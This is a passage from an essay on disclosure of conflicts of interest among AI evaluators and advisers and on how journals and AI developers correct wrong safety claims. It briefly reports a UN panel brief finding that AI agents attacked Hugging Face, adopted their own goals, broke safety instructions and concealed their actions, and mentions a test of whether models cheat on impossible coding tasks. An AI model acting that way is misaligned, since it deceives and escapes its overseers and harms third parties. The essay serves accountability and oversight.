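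Corvane's fee made up 5% of Larkfield's income. Donations from current and former Corvane employees and a grant from a shareholder's foundation brought the total connected to Corvane to 50%, so disclosing only the fee would understate how much Larkfield relied on Corvane. Larkfield's findings may still be correct, but if they are reassuring, someone else should repeat the test before a government or a large customer relies on them.

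The second marking is more informative than a promise that the job talks had no influence. Three of the four changes made the model look more dangerous, as one would expect if the tester had been lenient toward Corvane, but four changes are too few to show that he was. Larkfield could publish the original and revised scores so that others can judge.

Such a statement intrudes on people's privacy, particularly that of relatives who never agreed to appear in a safety report. Leaving out names helps, although colleagues will often guess who is meant. Larkfield would also need to keep the statement up to date. If one of the nine joined Corvane six months after publication, Larkfield should add a dated note to disclose the move and the date the job talks began.

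## Paid advisers, expert councils and public endorsements

Unlike an evaluation, an endorsement often gives readers only a name, with no results they can question. For example, a developer's launch page might quote a child psychologist who calls a new chatbot's parental controls "thoughtful and effective". Readers of the page cannot tell whether she spent a month watching teenagers try to get round the controls or an hour looking at slides, or whether the company paid her.

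### What the Endorsement Guides require

The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, contain the fullest American rules on endorsements. The Commission enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Guides set out how it applies that law to endorsements. They are not binding, but a company that ignores them risks an investigation and legal action.

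An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. A newspaper's film review becomes an endorsement when the film's producer quotes it in an advertisement. Similarly, a scientist with no link to a developer isn't making an endorsement when she praises its system card on her own blog, but the Guides apply if the developer copies her praise onto a product page.

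A material connection is a tie between endorser and seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. It can be a payment, a family relationship, a free product, early access or the possibility of being paid. The endorser must disclose it if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. The disclosure has to be hard to miss, so it isn't enough for an influencer to name her sponsor only on her profile page. It doesn't have to give every detail, so "Paid adviser to OpenAI" would probably satisfy the Guides whether the fee was $500 or $500,000.

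Experts must also examine the product at least as thoroughly as others with the same expertise would need to before reaching the same conclusion. The Federal Trade Commission gives the example of a dermatologist, a paid adviser to a drug company, who posts that its acne treatment is "clinically proven". If the study she received had obvious and serious flaws, both she and the company are liable. If the study looked sound but the company had hidden a larger one that found no benefit, only the company is liable. An AI researcher who vouches for a model after reading test results selected by the developer could be in either position, depending on what she should have noticed.

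An organisation's endorsement of a product must fairly reflect the organisation's collective judgement. A seller may not set up an "independent" institute to praise its own goods. Disclosing a payment is not always enough. A review website that sells higher rankings deceives its readers even if it admits taking the money, because the payment determines the ranking.

Endorsements can also go out of date. If a paint manufacturer changes its formula, it must ask the builder who endorsed the paint whether he still stands by his praise before running the advertisement again. This rule suits AI well because a developer may change a chatbot several times a year without changing its name, so an expert who praised the safeguards in March may never have seen the version on sale in September.

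### OpenAI's council and its physicians

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of eight researchers and clinicians to advise it on how ChatGPT and its video app, Sora, affect users' emotions and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) disclosed that the company had already been consulting many of them informally, including on parental controls. If one of these experts had praised the parental controls before the announcement, readers might not have known that she was partly reviewing her own advice.

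Robert K. Ross, a public health expert on the council, had previously advised OpenAI's nonprofit commission, according to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. The same article reported that the council had met only once, to introduce its members to the teams working on ChatGPT and Sora. Claiming then that the council had approved a feature would have failed the Guides' test for organisations, because its members had not yet had a chance to form a collective judgement.

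It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the members. OpenAI's website names them, but a parent who sees a member recommending ChatGPT on television may not know about the connection. The member should then mention the role and any fee. Advising a company does not in itself endorse its products, though, and a member may well have objected to them in meetings.

OpenAI's network of physicians is a different case because their work produced data. Later that month, OpenAI described a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries, more than 170 of whom had helped with its work on mental health conversations. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and others rated answers from different models. OpenAI reported that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. The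 clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings.

These figures make the exercise closer to a second-party evaluation than an endorsement. But when a company says that 170 experts helped improve its product, readers may think that all 170 approve of it. A clinician could rate an answer as better than GPT-4o's and still think that neither model should talk to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI also credited the same group with writing ideal answers and grading, so some clinicians may have graded a system they had helped to shape. It is unclear whether or how OpenAI paid them. A fuller account would include their hourly rate, how many did both jobs and how many were willing to endorse the final product.

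### Company money in political campaigns

The Guides cover messages that promote a product, so most advocacy about laws falls outside them. If a developer pays a professor to write a newspaper column against a bill, for example, she is not advertising the developer's chatbot. The newspaper's own policy may still require her to disclose the fee.

The Guides define "product" to include a company or a whole industry, which blurs this boundary. If an influencer takes $5,000 from a group funded by AI companies and tells parents that American AI is safe for their children, her post looks like a promotional message for an industry. If she also asks them to oppose a state bill, the post becomes political speech as well, which the US Constitution strongly protects, and the Commission would find it harder to act. Her followers need to know about the $5,000 in both cases.

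Such campaigns are well funded. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which campaigns for more AI safeguards.

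Leading the Future is a political committee that must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Public First Action is a nonprofit that generally doesn't have to publish its donors, so disclosure depended on Anthropic. Someone watching a 30-second video doesn't learn from either kind of disclosure where the money came from. A group that gets most of its money from one company or its executives should name them in the video.

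A smaller conflict of interest caused more argument in 2024, during the debate on SB 1047. The California bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. In July 2024, Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, launched publicly with tools for testing and securing AI systems. Critics pointed out that a law requiring safety checks could bring such a company customers. Hendrycks soon announced that he would give up his shares and stay on as an unpaid adviser. He also challenged venture capitalists opposing the bill to divest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

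Divestment was a better response than disclosure alone because it removed the financial gain that critics had identified. Hendrycks still had a role at Gray Swan, however, and had to disclose it. Because he divested after opponents had made the shares an issue, they could portray the decision as damage control. His challenge to the investors was partly fair. A venture capital firm with large holdings in AI companies had much more money at stake in the bill than he did, but people already knew that such firms held investments. His own stake was smaller but less expected, so under the Guides' test it would have been the one to disclose.

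### The UN panel and its donors

The same question about expectations arose in 2026 over the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose authority rests on its independence. The General Assembly had created the 40-member panel to give governments a common account of the evidence. When Secretary-General António Guterres presented his nominees in February, he called the panel a "fully independent scientific body" and said its members would serve in a personal capacity, according to a UN transcript.

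Some members nevertheless work for AI developers. *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report by the Slovak news agency SITA, identified two of them at the time: Joelle Barral, a research executive at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a researcher at Microsoft. Because Barral serves in a personal capacity, Google cannot instruct her on what to write, but it can still pay her salary.

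The rules for handling such interests were slow to appear. In June, Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* pointed out that the panel's founding document set out no process for making its rules. At the UN-backed panels on climate change and biodiversity, a meeting of member governments decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Citizen Portal reported that a UN official had told reporters that the founding resolution required safeguards against conflicts and that members would be unpaid. However, such safeguards can leave readers uninformed if members declare their interests only to UN staff.

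The panel's preliminary report, published in July, named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objected that the report gave no amounts and included no declarations of interests from members. The article complained that readers could not tell how the panel managed its donors' influence, but it did not treat these gaps as evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

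On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The statement announcing it, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), described the panel's members as "independent experts". The brief was critical of the industry, finding that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

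Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This is not an admission of bias, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the panel "fully independent". The acknowledgement would have been more useful alongside the brief than after a journalist's investigation.

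The phrase "financed AI giants" can also hide differences between donors' interests. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page discloses that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, is co-president of LawZero. LawZero is a nonprofit that launched in 2025 to develop safer AI, and its early donors included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, so he gains if its shares rise. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and the grant did not make Open Philanthropy a shareholder.

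Bengio's other posts have drawn similar questions. Kahl (2026) notes in a blog post, *One Expert, Many Seats*, that the British government gave notice in April 2025 of a non-competitive £720,000 contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was his position as chair of the International AI Safety Report, which the government had commissioned. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl argues that nobody has shown who checks the appointments in combination, and two recent government answers in the House of Lords did not settle the point. He does not allege that any single appointment broke the rules. A simple remedy would be one public list of all an adviser's posts and grants, which would let anyone check.

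People don't expect some other UN bodies to be independent. Common Dreams reported in July that the UN and its telecommunications agency were setting up an "AI for Good" commission, with the chief executive of Salesforce as co-chair and the chief executive of Amazon among its members. Its advice may well favour the industry, but anyone who reads the list of names can allow for that. The scientific panel needs fuller disclosure because the UN asks people to trust it more than the commission.

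### Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave an early example of frank disclosure. In March 2017 it announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board. A grant of that size works as an endorsement because other donors and potential staff may take it as a sign that someone has examined the recipient closely and approved.

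The announcement's section on relationships disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It added that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Few organisations would publish this much. Open Philanthropy said who was involved and how close they were in the same document as the decision, without waiting for a journalist to ask. Readers could see from the disclosure that the person leading the grant-maker was about to marry into the family of one of the recipient's senior researchers, but they could not learn what a disinterested person would have decided. To show that, Open Philanthropy would have had to give the decision to someone outside the household and explain what that person concluded.

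The 2017 grant disclosure also described relationships only as they stood at the time. Dario and Daniela Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic, and Karnofsky later took a job there. Anyone who now cites the grant as a sign of OpenAI's merits, or cites Karnofsky's views on AI companies, needs to know about those later events.

### Whether unpaid advisers must disclose

An unpaid adviser, like an evaluator who takes no fee, may still depend on the developer for early access to models, data for research papers or a later job. The Endorsement Guides count early access and possible payment as potential material connections, so an unpaid adviser who promotes a product may well have to disclose that connection.

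A duty to list every unpaid conversation would discourage experts from giving developers useful warnings. A doctor who phones a company to report a dangerous answer should not be labelled its adviser for life. A workable rule is that experts disclose any title, continuing role or benefit that the company can withdraw whenever they speak publicly about the company or its competitors. They need not disclose a single unpaid call unless they are praising the result of their own advice.

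### How remote a donor's stake can be

Ties through donors are harder to limit, because almost all funding can eventually be traced to the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public. If so, Redwood investigated an incident at one company while its field's future income depended partly on the value of such companies.

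An expert's institute can lose much more by annoying a donor who owns a developer's shares than through a fall in the shares themselves. Suppose a donor has a fortune of $2 billion, a tenth of it in the developer's shares, and gives the institute $3 million a year. The expert criticises the developer and its shares fall by 20%, which reduces the donor's fortune by 2%. If he cuts all his giving in proportion, the institute loses $60,000. If the criticism annoys him and he stops giving, it loses the whole $3 million. Even with nine-tenths of his fortune in the shares, the proportional cut would be $540,000.

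The donor's freedom to end the grant is therefore usually a bigger threat to the expert's independence than the share price. This suggests that an expert should name any donor who supplies, say, 10% or more of her institute's income and has a substantial holding in an AI developer, and should state when the grant comes up for renewal. When she endorses a developer, she need not disclose a donor who gave a small sum five years ago and has no say over future funding, even if he owns shares. The 10% figure is arbitrary, but a fixed threshold would at least stop critics from choosing a new one for each opponent.

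### Whether belief in a cause is an interest

Critics sometimes object to an expert's beliefs as well as their financial interests. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, attacked METR partly because its chief executive had advocated open borders. That view has no obvious bearing on whether METR can measure how long a task an AI model can complete. The paper also objected that METR collaborates with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half of its funding from the US government. This is an institutional tie, though a fairly distant one.

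Beliefs about AI itself are more relevant, and they affect how people read ambiguous evidence. Someone who has argued for ten years that AI could kill everyone will probably find a worrying test result more convincing than a sceptic does. But treating belief as a conflict of interest would disqualify everyone who had reached a conclusion, including the sceptic, and leave the judging to people who had given the subject little thought. Bero and Grundy's objection to counting every kind of interest as a conflict applies strongly here.

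A belief creates a conflict of interest when a person would lose something by abandoning it. The director of a group that raises money by warning about AI might lose donors, and possibly her job, if she announced that the danger was small. The head of a trade association who became alarmed about AI would face the same problem. Both should disclose their roles, because those reveal the incentive, but neither should have to disclose unrelated opinions, such as her views on immigration.

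### When ties replace the argument

The main objection to this scrutiny is that it lets people dismiss a claim without answering it. Finding out who funded an expert's institute is much easier than working out whether she is right about AI agents. In a small field, almost everyone has some tie that a determined critic can find. Whether SB 1047 would have been a good law did not depend on what Hendrycks owned, and selling his shares did not change the bill's text.

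This objection is right about arguments that readers can check for themselves. The UN panel's brief states that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has confirmed this and METR has investigated it, so the panel's donors are irrelevant to that claim. The brief's announcement also concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Because that is a broad judgement about an uncertain future, most readers have to rely on the people making it. The more readers have to rely on someone's judgement, the more attention that person's ties deserve, so ties matter more for a one-sentence endorsement than for a report with its data attached.

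Comparing experts with different interests is often more useful than discounting one of them. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported that Barral warned against "investing in fear" at an event on the day the brief appeared. Maria Ressa, a journalist and the panel's other co-chair, also criticised the extremes of the debate, and Bengio, who has warned about AI risks for years, called for "a global rational discussion". Neither works for Barral's employer, Google DeepMind. Their agreement doesn't prove her right, but it makes the company's possible interest in keeping the public calm a poor explanation for what she said.

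### What an endorsement should state

An endorsement is short, so its disclosure has to be short enough to sit beside it. It should cover the expert's role, pay and shares, what she examined, and whether the developer chose or approved her words. For the psychologist on the launch page, that takes four sentences:

> Dr Osei has advised us since March for $12,000 a year and owns no shares in the company. She used version 2.1 of the parental controls for six hours in August. She read our summary of the test results but not the results themselves. We chose this quotation from her four-page review, and she approved it.

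Companies are most likely to leave out the last two sentences. Readers learn from them that nobody outside the company had checked its summary, and that there are four pages in which Dr Osei may have been less complimentary. The company should link to the full review. When it releases version 3, it should ask her again or take the quotation down.

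## How correction and retraction work in science

A company can take down an endorsement that no longer fits its product, but a wrong test result is harder to undo. Other people may already have cited it or acted on it, and deleting it would not warn them. Scientific journals deal with this by publishing notices about their own articles. Many follow the advice of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a British charity whose members include journals and publishers.

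### What each notice tells the reader

| Notice | What it tells readers about the findings | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A stated detail was wrong, but the conclusions hold | Stays online with a link to the notice |
| Expression of concern | The findings may be unreliable, and the editor does not yet know or cannot find out | Stays online with a link to the notice |
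| Retraction | Nobody should rely on the findings | Stays online, marked as retracted |
| New version | Nothing, unless the authors explain what they changed | Depends on the website |
| Withdrawal | The authors or publisher no longer put the work forward, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the findings | Depends on the website |

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe retraction as a way to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". Both honest mistakes and fraud can lead to retraction. Authors have more reason to resist a retraction if they expect readers to assume it means fraud, so it helps when the notice makes the reason clear.

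Publishers use these words inconsistently. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) therefore advises each publisher to make its own definitions public. NISO is the National Information Standards Organization, an American body that writes standards for publishers and libraries.

### From complaint to decision

Anyone can start the correction process, including an anonymous reader. COPE's *Dealing with concerns about the integrity of published research* (2023), a discussion document, asks complainants for evidence and advises journals to display a central email address for concerns. The journal should acknowledge the complaint, say when it will respond and report the outcome. It should not reveal the complainant's identity to the authors without permission. If the complainant rejects the outcome, an editor who is confident in the decision can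 restate it once and close the case, so that one persistent critic doesn't take up all the editor's time.

The editor checks whether the article is reliable, for example by asking the authors for their data. The authors' university or other employer investigates whether anyone cheated. COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explained this division in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026). She quoted COPE's advice that an editor who is confident an article is unreliable should retract it without waiting for the institution to finish its investigation. An editor might see within a week that a graph does not match the data, while a university might need a year to establish whether someone altered it deliberately.

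To limit the influence of business interests, COPE wants the editor to make the final decision, unless the editor has a conflict of interest. The publisher can help investigate and make recommendations.

Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the criteria for correcting or retracting a paper. A correction suits a small error that leaves the conclusions intact and involves no misconduct. Retraction requires clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that there was misconduct, such as plagiarism or rigged peer review. Failure to disclose a major conflict of interest is also a ground for retraction, so a paper can be retracted over its authors' finances even if nobody has found a mistake in the data. A review article can also be retracted if the studies it relies on are retracted.

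A journal publishes an expression of concern when there are credible doubts about a paper that the editor cannot yet resolve, perhaps because the authors have not produced their data. The New England Journal of Medicine published one about the VIGOR trial in 2005. COPE recommends this notice when an inquiry is likely to take several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The journal may later replace the notice with a correction or a retraction, or find that the concern was mistaken. If the doubts cannot be resolved, the notice can become permanent.

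COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2019) recommended that notices identify the article, say who is retracting it and give the reasons in factual language. The 2025 version adds that a notice should mention any relevant outside investigation and can credit the person who raised the problem, if that person agrees. It also covers batches of fraudulent papers, which often come from paper mills (businesses that sell fake research). Each notice in a batch should state that the article is one of a group with the same problem.

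### Marking the article and passing on the notice

A retracted article normally stays online because other papers have cited it, and their readers may need to see what it claimed. Deleting it would also leave downloaded copies in circulation without a warning. ACM (2018), a computing society that publishes journals and conference papers, has a policy to keep both the changes and the original versions accessible, so that the record is complete. Publishers remove the full text only in rare cases, such as a court order, a threat to someone's privacy or a danger to public health. Even then, NISO expects the title, authors and other details to remain.

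Readers often find articles through databases and search tools, which may not show that the journal has retracted them. In *How you can help improve the visibility of retractions* (2024), the librarian Caitlin Bakker described how 26 representatives from across the industry spent two years working on NISO's recommendations on this problem. The recommendations cover only how to communicate retractions and leave the decision to retract to editors.

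The publisher should add "RETRACTED:" to the start of the article's title, with the colon to distinguish the label from a title that begins with the word "Retracted". It should also watermark the PDF, put the retraction date on the first page, and link the article and the notice to each other. The notice must be free to read, even if the article is not.

The publisher then sends the new status to databases and archives in machine-readable form. It should also try to inform whoever is responsible for related work, such as an earlier draft on another website or a review that used the retracted data. NISO suggests considering whether to tell the authors' employers and funders, the peer reviewers and the person who complained. A label for the reason would help software sort retractions, but NISO warns that a missing misconduct label does not rule out misconduct, because the law may prevent a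 publisher from mentioning it.

### Where the system fails

Retraction is slow. Steen, Casadevall and Fang calculated in 2013 that 2,047 retracted articles in PubMed, a biomedical database, were retracted an average of 33 months after publication. The average was 50 months for articles published in or before 2002 and 24 months for later ones. The later average is lower partly because an article from 2010 could not yet have taken ten years to retract. All these figures include the time before anyone noticed a problem.

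But journals also add delays. Andrew Grey, a researcher in New Zealand whose investigations have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that a notice can take many months to appear after the decision to retract. He thought a few weeks should be enough. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that it had set no time limit because the length of the decision process varies so much. That variation is a good reason not to set a deadline for the investigation, but it doesn't explain why a notice should take months once the editor has decided.

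Expressions of concern are meant to protect readers during such delays, but Retraction Watch's *When — and how — should journals flag papers* (2018) reported that they can linger indefinitely, leaving researchers unsure what to make of an article. NISO now advises editors who do not intend to follow up on a concern to say so in the notice.

Even a prompt retraction may do little to change how people use an article. In *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, a presentation to a National Academies study, Bakker (2025) reports that only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. The figure comes from studies of citations made after retraction, so ordinary delay does not explain it. Some authors may have copied the reference from an older paper or kept a PDF from before the retraction.

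No outside authority makes journals follow this guidance. NISO's recommendations are voluntary. COPE brought back a code of conduct for its members in 2026 after they complained that its previous framework was not specific enough, but Ridgway stressed that COPE "is not a regulator".

### Correction in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences and on arXiv, a website where authors post papers, usually before peer review. When authors revise a paper, arXiv numbers the new version and keeps the old ones available. The version number doesn't show whether they fixed a spelling mistake or reversed the main finding. They can explain the change in a comment, but people who downloaded the earlier version receive no alert. Authors can also withdraw a paper, which adds a new entry with a reason and leaves the earlier versions readable. The authors usually make these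 decisions themselves, so a reader who finds a serious error has no editor to ask for a correction.

Conferences peer-review papers, but their organisers then move on to the next year's event. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board to remove a flawed paper, no means of attaching a correction and no way to force authors to withdraw. That is slightly too strong for NeurIPS, one of the biggest. Its current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) lets it revoke a paper's publication status for violations of its code of ethics, even after the conference, or if no author presents the paper. Authors also get a short period after the conference to correct honest mistakes through minor changes.

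An independent analysis later found that at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 cited work that does not exist, a typical mistake of AI writing tools. The conference's board replied that such references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, the blogger Jessica objected that citations are evidence and that the conference should treat invented ones as seriously as invented results. By COPE's criteria, the board had a point, because a paper's conclusions can still be sound when a reference is bad. But even a small error calls for a correction, and the board's statement did not promise any.

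Without an official notice, a criticism rarely reaches everyone who reads the original paper. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues report that a critique published in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible. Researchers can learn this only by piecing together scattered online comments. A 2020 OpenAI paper presented a formula as exact when it gave only an upper limit, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no attempt to check how the error had affected studies that used the formula.

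One proposal is for conferences to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers would submit challenges to published papers, including papers whose experiments can be repeated but whose conclusions are misleading. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and about something important, and the original authors could respond. The conference would then link an accepted critique to the paper it criticised. A separate track would help because ordinary reviewers tend to be indifferent to criticism of work they don't know, and a few have ties to the authors being criticised.

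The main risks are that rivals would use the track for feuds and that refutations would themselves be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention researchers who critiqued a defence against adversarial attacks, then had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. A reply from the researchers being criticised would catch some such mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues also stand to benefit from the proposal, since they have published several refutations and released another as a sample submission. They are open about this, and it does not weaken their account of the gap.

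A refutation is still weaker than a retraction. The reader gets two linked papers that disagree, and nobody with authority announces that the first is unreliable. That is appropriate for a real scientific dispute, such as whether AI models deteriorate when they train on the output of other models, but readers would be better off with such an announcement when the first paper contains a plain calculation error.

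NeurIPS has since adopted something close to the proposal but narrower. *MLRC 2026* announced that a long-running challenge to reproduce published results would become an official track at the December 2026 conference. Failures to reproduce a result are as welcome as successes. A paper must first be accepted by the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, and NeurIPS does not include it in its own proceedings. Researchers will get more credit for checking each other's work, but a failed reproduction doesn't change the original paper's status.

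### A procedure for system cards

A system card is easier to change than any of these papers because the developer publishes it on its own website and can replace the file without telling anyone (a "silent edit"). A system card has no editor, so the company that made the claim also decides whether it was wrong. A developer could adapt the journals' procedure as follows.

The first page of the card should give an address for reporting errors. The developer should accept anonymous reports, as journals do. Anonymity matters more here because the person most likely to spot a mistake may be an employee or an evaluator who needs the company's goodwill. A copy of each report should go to someone outside the team that wrote the card, so the team cannot quietly ignore it.

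The developer should acknowledge a report within two working days. Within 14 days, it should either publish a decision or issue an expression of concern. These deadlines are somewhat arbitrary, but the several months that COPE tolerates would be too long. The public may already be using the model, and the developer might replace it before the inquiry ends.

The person who decides on the notice should not work for the product team or report to its head. COPE's rule about conflicted editors would exclude almost everyone at a company whose staff own its shares, so an outsider is preferable. The outsider could be an embedded evaluator or a retired scientist with a fixed fee and a contract that the company cannot end early. The product team would still supply data and explanations, much as authors do. The outsider also needs the power to publish the notice without the company's approval, except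 for narrow security redactions.

The notice should be dated and appear at the top of the card. It should state the old claim, the corrected claim, the cause of the error, who found it, which conclusions it affects, and which other results might share the fault. If one faulty program graded tests for four models, all four cards need a notice, as in COPE's advice on batches.

Every version of the card should stay online with its number and date, and any version with a retracted finding should carry a notice of the retraction on its first page. The developer may remove material that could help someone cause harm, but it should follow NISO's practice for removed articles and leave a record of what it took out and why.

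Journals rarely know who has read an article, but a developer has a list of its business customers and can email them all the same day. It should also tell the outside evaluators and government bodies that received the card, and any expert whose endorsement relied on the claim. It should add the same notice to any of its other documents that repeat the result.

The last step has no equivalent in publishing, because a journal that retracts a paper doesn't have to decide whether a product is still safe to sell. The developer should require in advance that the people who approved a release reconsider it if the corrected result would have failed the release test. Until they decide, the developer should limit access to the affected abilities or add safeguards.

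This rule has a serious drawback. It gives a developer a reason not to look for its own mistakes, since finding one could mean losing a product. Outsiders therefore need to be able to report errors, and someone outside the product team should decide what to do about them. A developer worried about time-wasters can close weak or repetitive complaints after one reply, as a journal can, and publish a yearly count of reports and outcomes to show that it isn't dismissing good complaints.

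### A refusal rate that falls from 98% to 89%

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer that hired Larkfield, releases a model and reports in its system card that the model refuses 98% of requests for help with biological weapons. Corvane had sent the model 1,000 such requests and counted 980 refusals. Corvane's safety framework requires a refusal rate of at least 95%, so the model passed.

On 5 March, an outside researcher reports that one of the published sample answers begins "I'm sorry" and then gives detailed instructions. The program Corvane used to grade responses counted any answer that opened with an apology as a refusal. Corvane acknowledges the report the next day. By 9 March, a staff member has reread 100 of the supposed refusals and found nine that gave real help. The decision-maker now has a credible concern but not a reliable figure, so she publishes an expression of concern.

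Two people then reread all 980 answers and find 90 that the program misgraded. The model refused 890 of the 1,000 requests, or 89%. The correction lowers the refusal rate by only nine percentage points but raises failures from 20 to 110, or from 2% to 11%, so the model gives dangerous help five and a half times as often as the card claimed.

The difference is larger still for someone who keeps trying. If five requests each had an independent chance of success, the chance of getting help at least once would be about 10% under the old figure (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 44% under the new one (1 − 0.89⁵). Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse similar requests for the same reason, but the example shows why developers should report failures as well as refusals.

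A correction would not be enough, because the error changes the conclusion. The model misses the 95% threshold by more than chance could explain in a test of this size. The finding that its safeguards were adequate needs a retraction, while the unrelated parts of the card can stand:

> 17 March 2027. We retract the finding in section 4 that this model's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate. We reported that it refused 98% of dangerous requests. The correct figure is 89%, which is below our 95% threshold for release. Our grading program counted any answer that began with an apology as a refusal. Dr Lena Marsh reported the error on 5 March. We have blocked biology questions from unverified users while our release committee reconsiders its decision. The same program graded the tests in sections 5 and 7, and readers should not rely on those results until we have checked them. The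 rest of this card stands. Version 1 remains available with this notice attached.

Corvane must tell its release committee first, because the committee relied on the wrong figure when it approved the model. On the day of the notice, Corvane should write to every customer with access to the model, starting with those who have built public products on it and may need their own safeguards. It should also tell government testers and Larkfield, since either may have skipped a test because the 98% figure made it seem unnecessary. Corvane should reply to Dr Marsh with the outcome and ask whether the notice describes her report correctly.

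If Corvane's threshold had been 85%, the model would still have passed, and a correction would be the right notice, provided the conclusion did not depend on the 98% figure. Corvane should still send the correction to the same people, because a customer with a stricter threshold may have relied on that figure.

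## How AI safety claims have been corrected

The best-documented real corrections of claims about AI are smaller than Corvane's. Anthropic has fixed incorrect scores and test descriptions in its system cards, often within days. METR and Epoch AI have corrected measurements that people use to judge how capable AI models are. MIT's Sloan School of Management took down a paper on AI-driven ransomware after security experts ridiculed it. None of the notices mentions anyone reconsidering a decision because of the error.

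### Anthropic's changelogs

Anthropic puts a dated list of changes near the front of its system cards. One entry in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, corrects a claim about ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Some of the puzzles are public, and others are semi-private so that developers cannot easily train on them. Anthropic first wrote that it had trained the model on only the public training puzzles. Later the same day, it admitted that it had mixed the public training and test puzzles together and trained on the mixture.

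Anthropic also replaced a graph of public test scores, which such training could inflate, with a graph of semi-private scores. It added that all its reported numbers came from the semi-private set, which it had not used for training. That is hard to reconcile with the original graph, unless "numbers" means only those in the text. Readers would need the first version of the card to check.

Another correction took much longer. In May 2025, Anthropic published wrong results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", which tests whether a model cheats when it cannot complete a coding task honestly. It published the right numbers on 5 August, but in a document about a later model, Opus 4.1. It did not correct the original until 2 September, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2025) for the two older models. For four weeks, the two documents gave different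 results for the same test, with no warning in the older one.

Most corrections came faster. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that, a day after publication, the company removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to the new model. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic took six days to correct the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". The difference matters because a model with no token limit can keep working on a problem it would otherwise have had to abandon. An outside team that repeated the test with a limit of a million tokens might have got a lower score and not known why.

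Many other entries are trivial. Anthropic recorded a repeated "of" in the Opus 4.5 card, and in the Opus 4.6 card it lowered a score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Recording such small changes makes a large one harder to hide, but also makes important entries easy to miss. The admission about training on test puzzles appears in the same list as a mistake in a caption. Anthropic could put any entry that changes a finding at the top and mark it as a correction.

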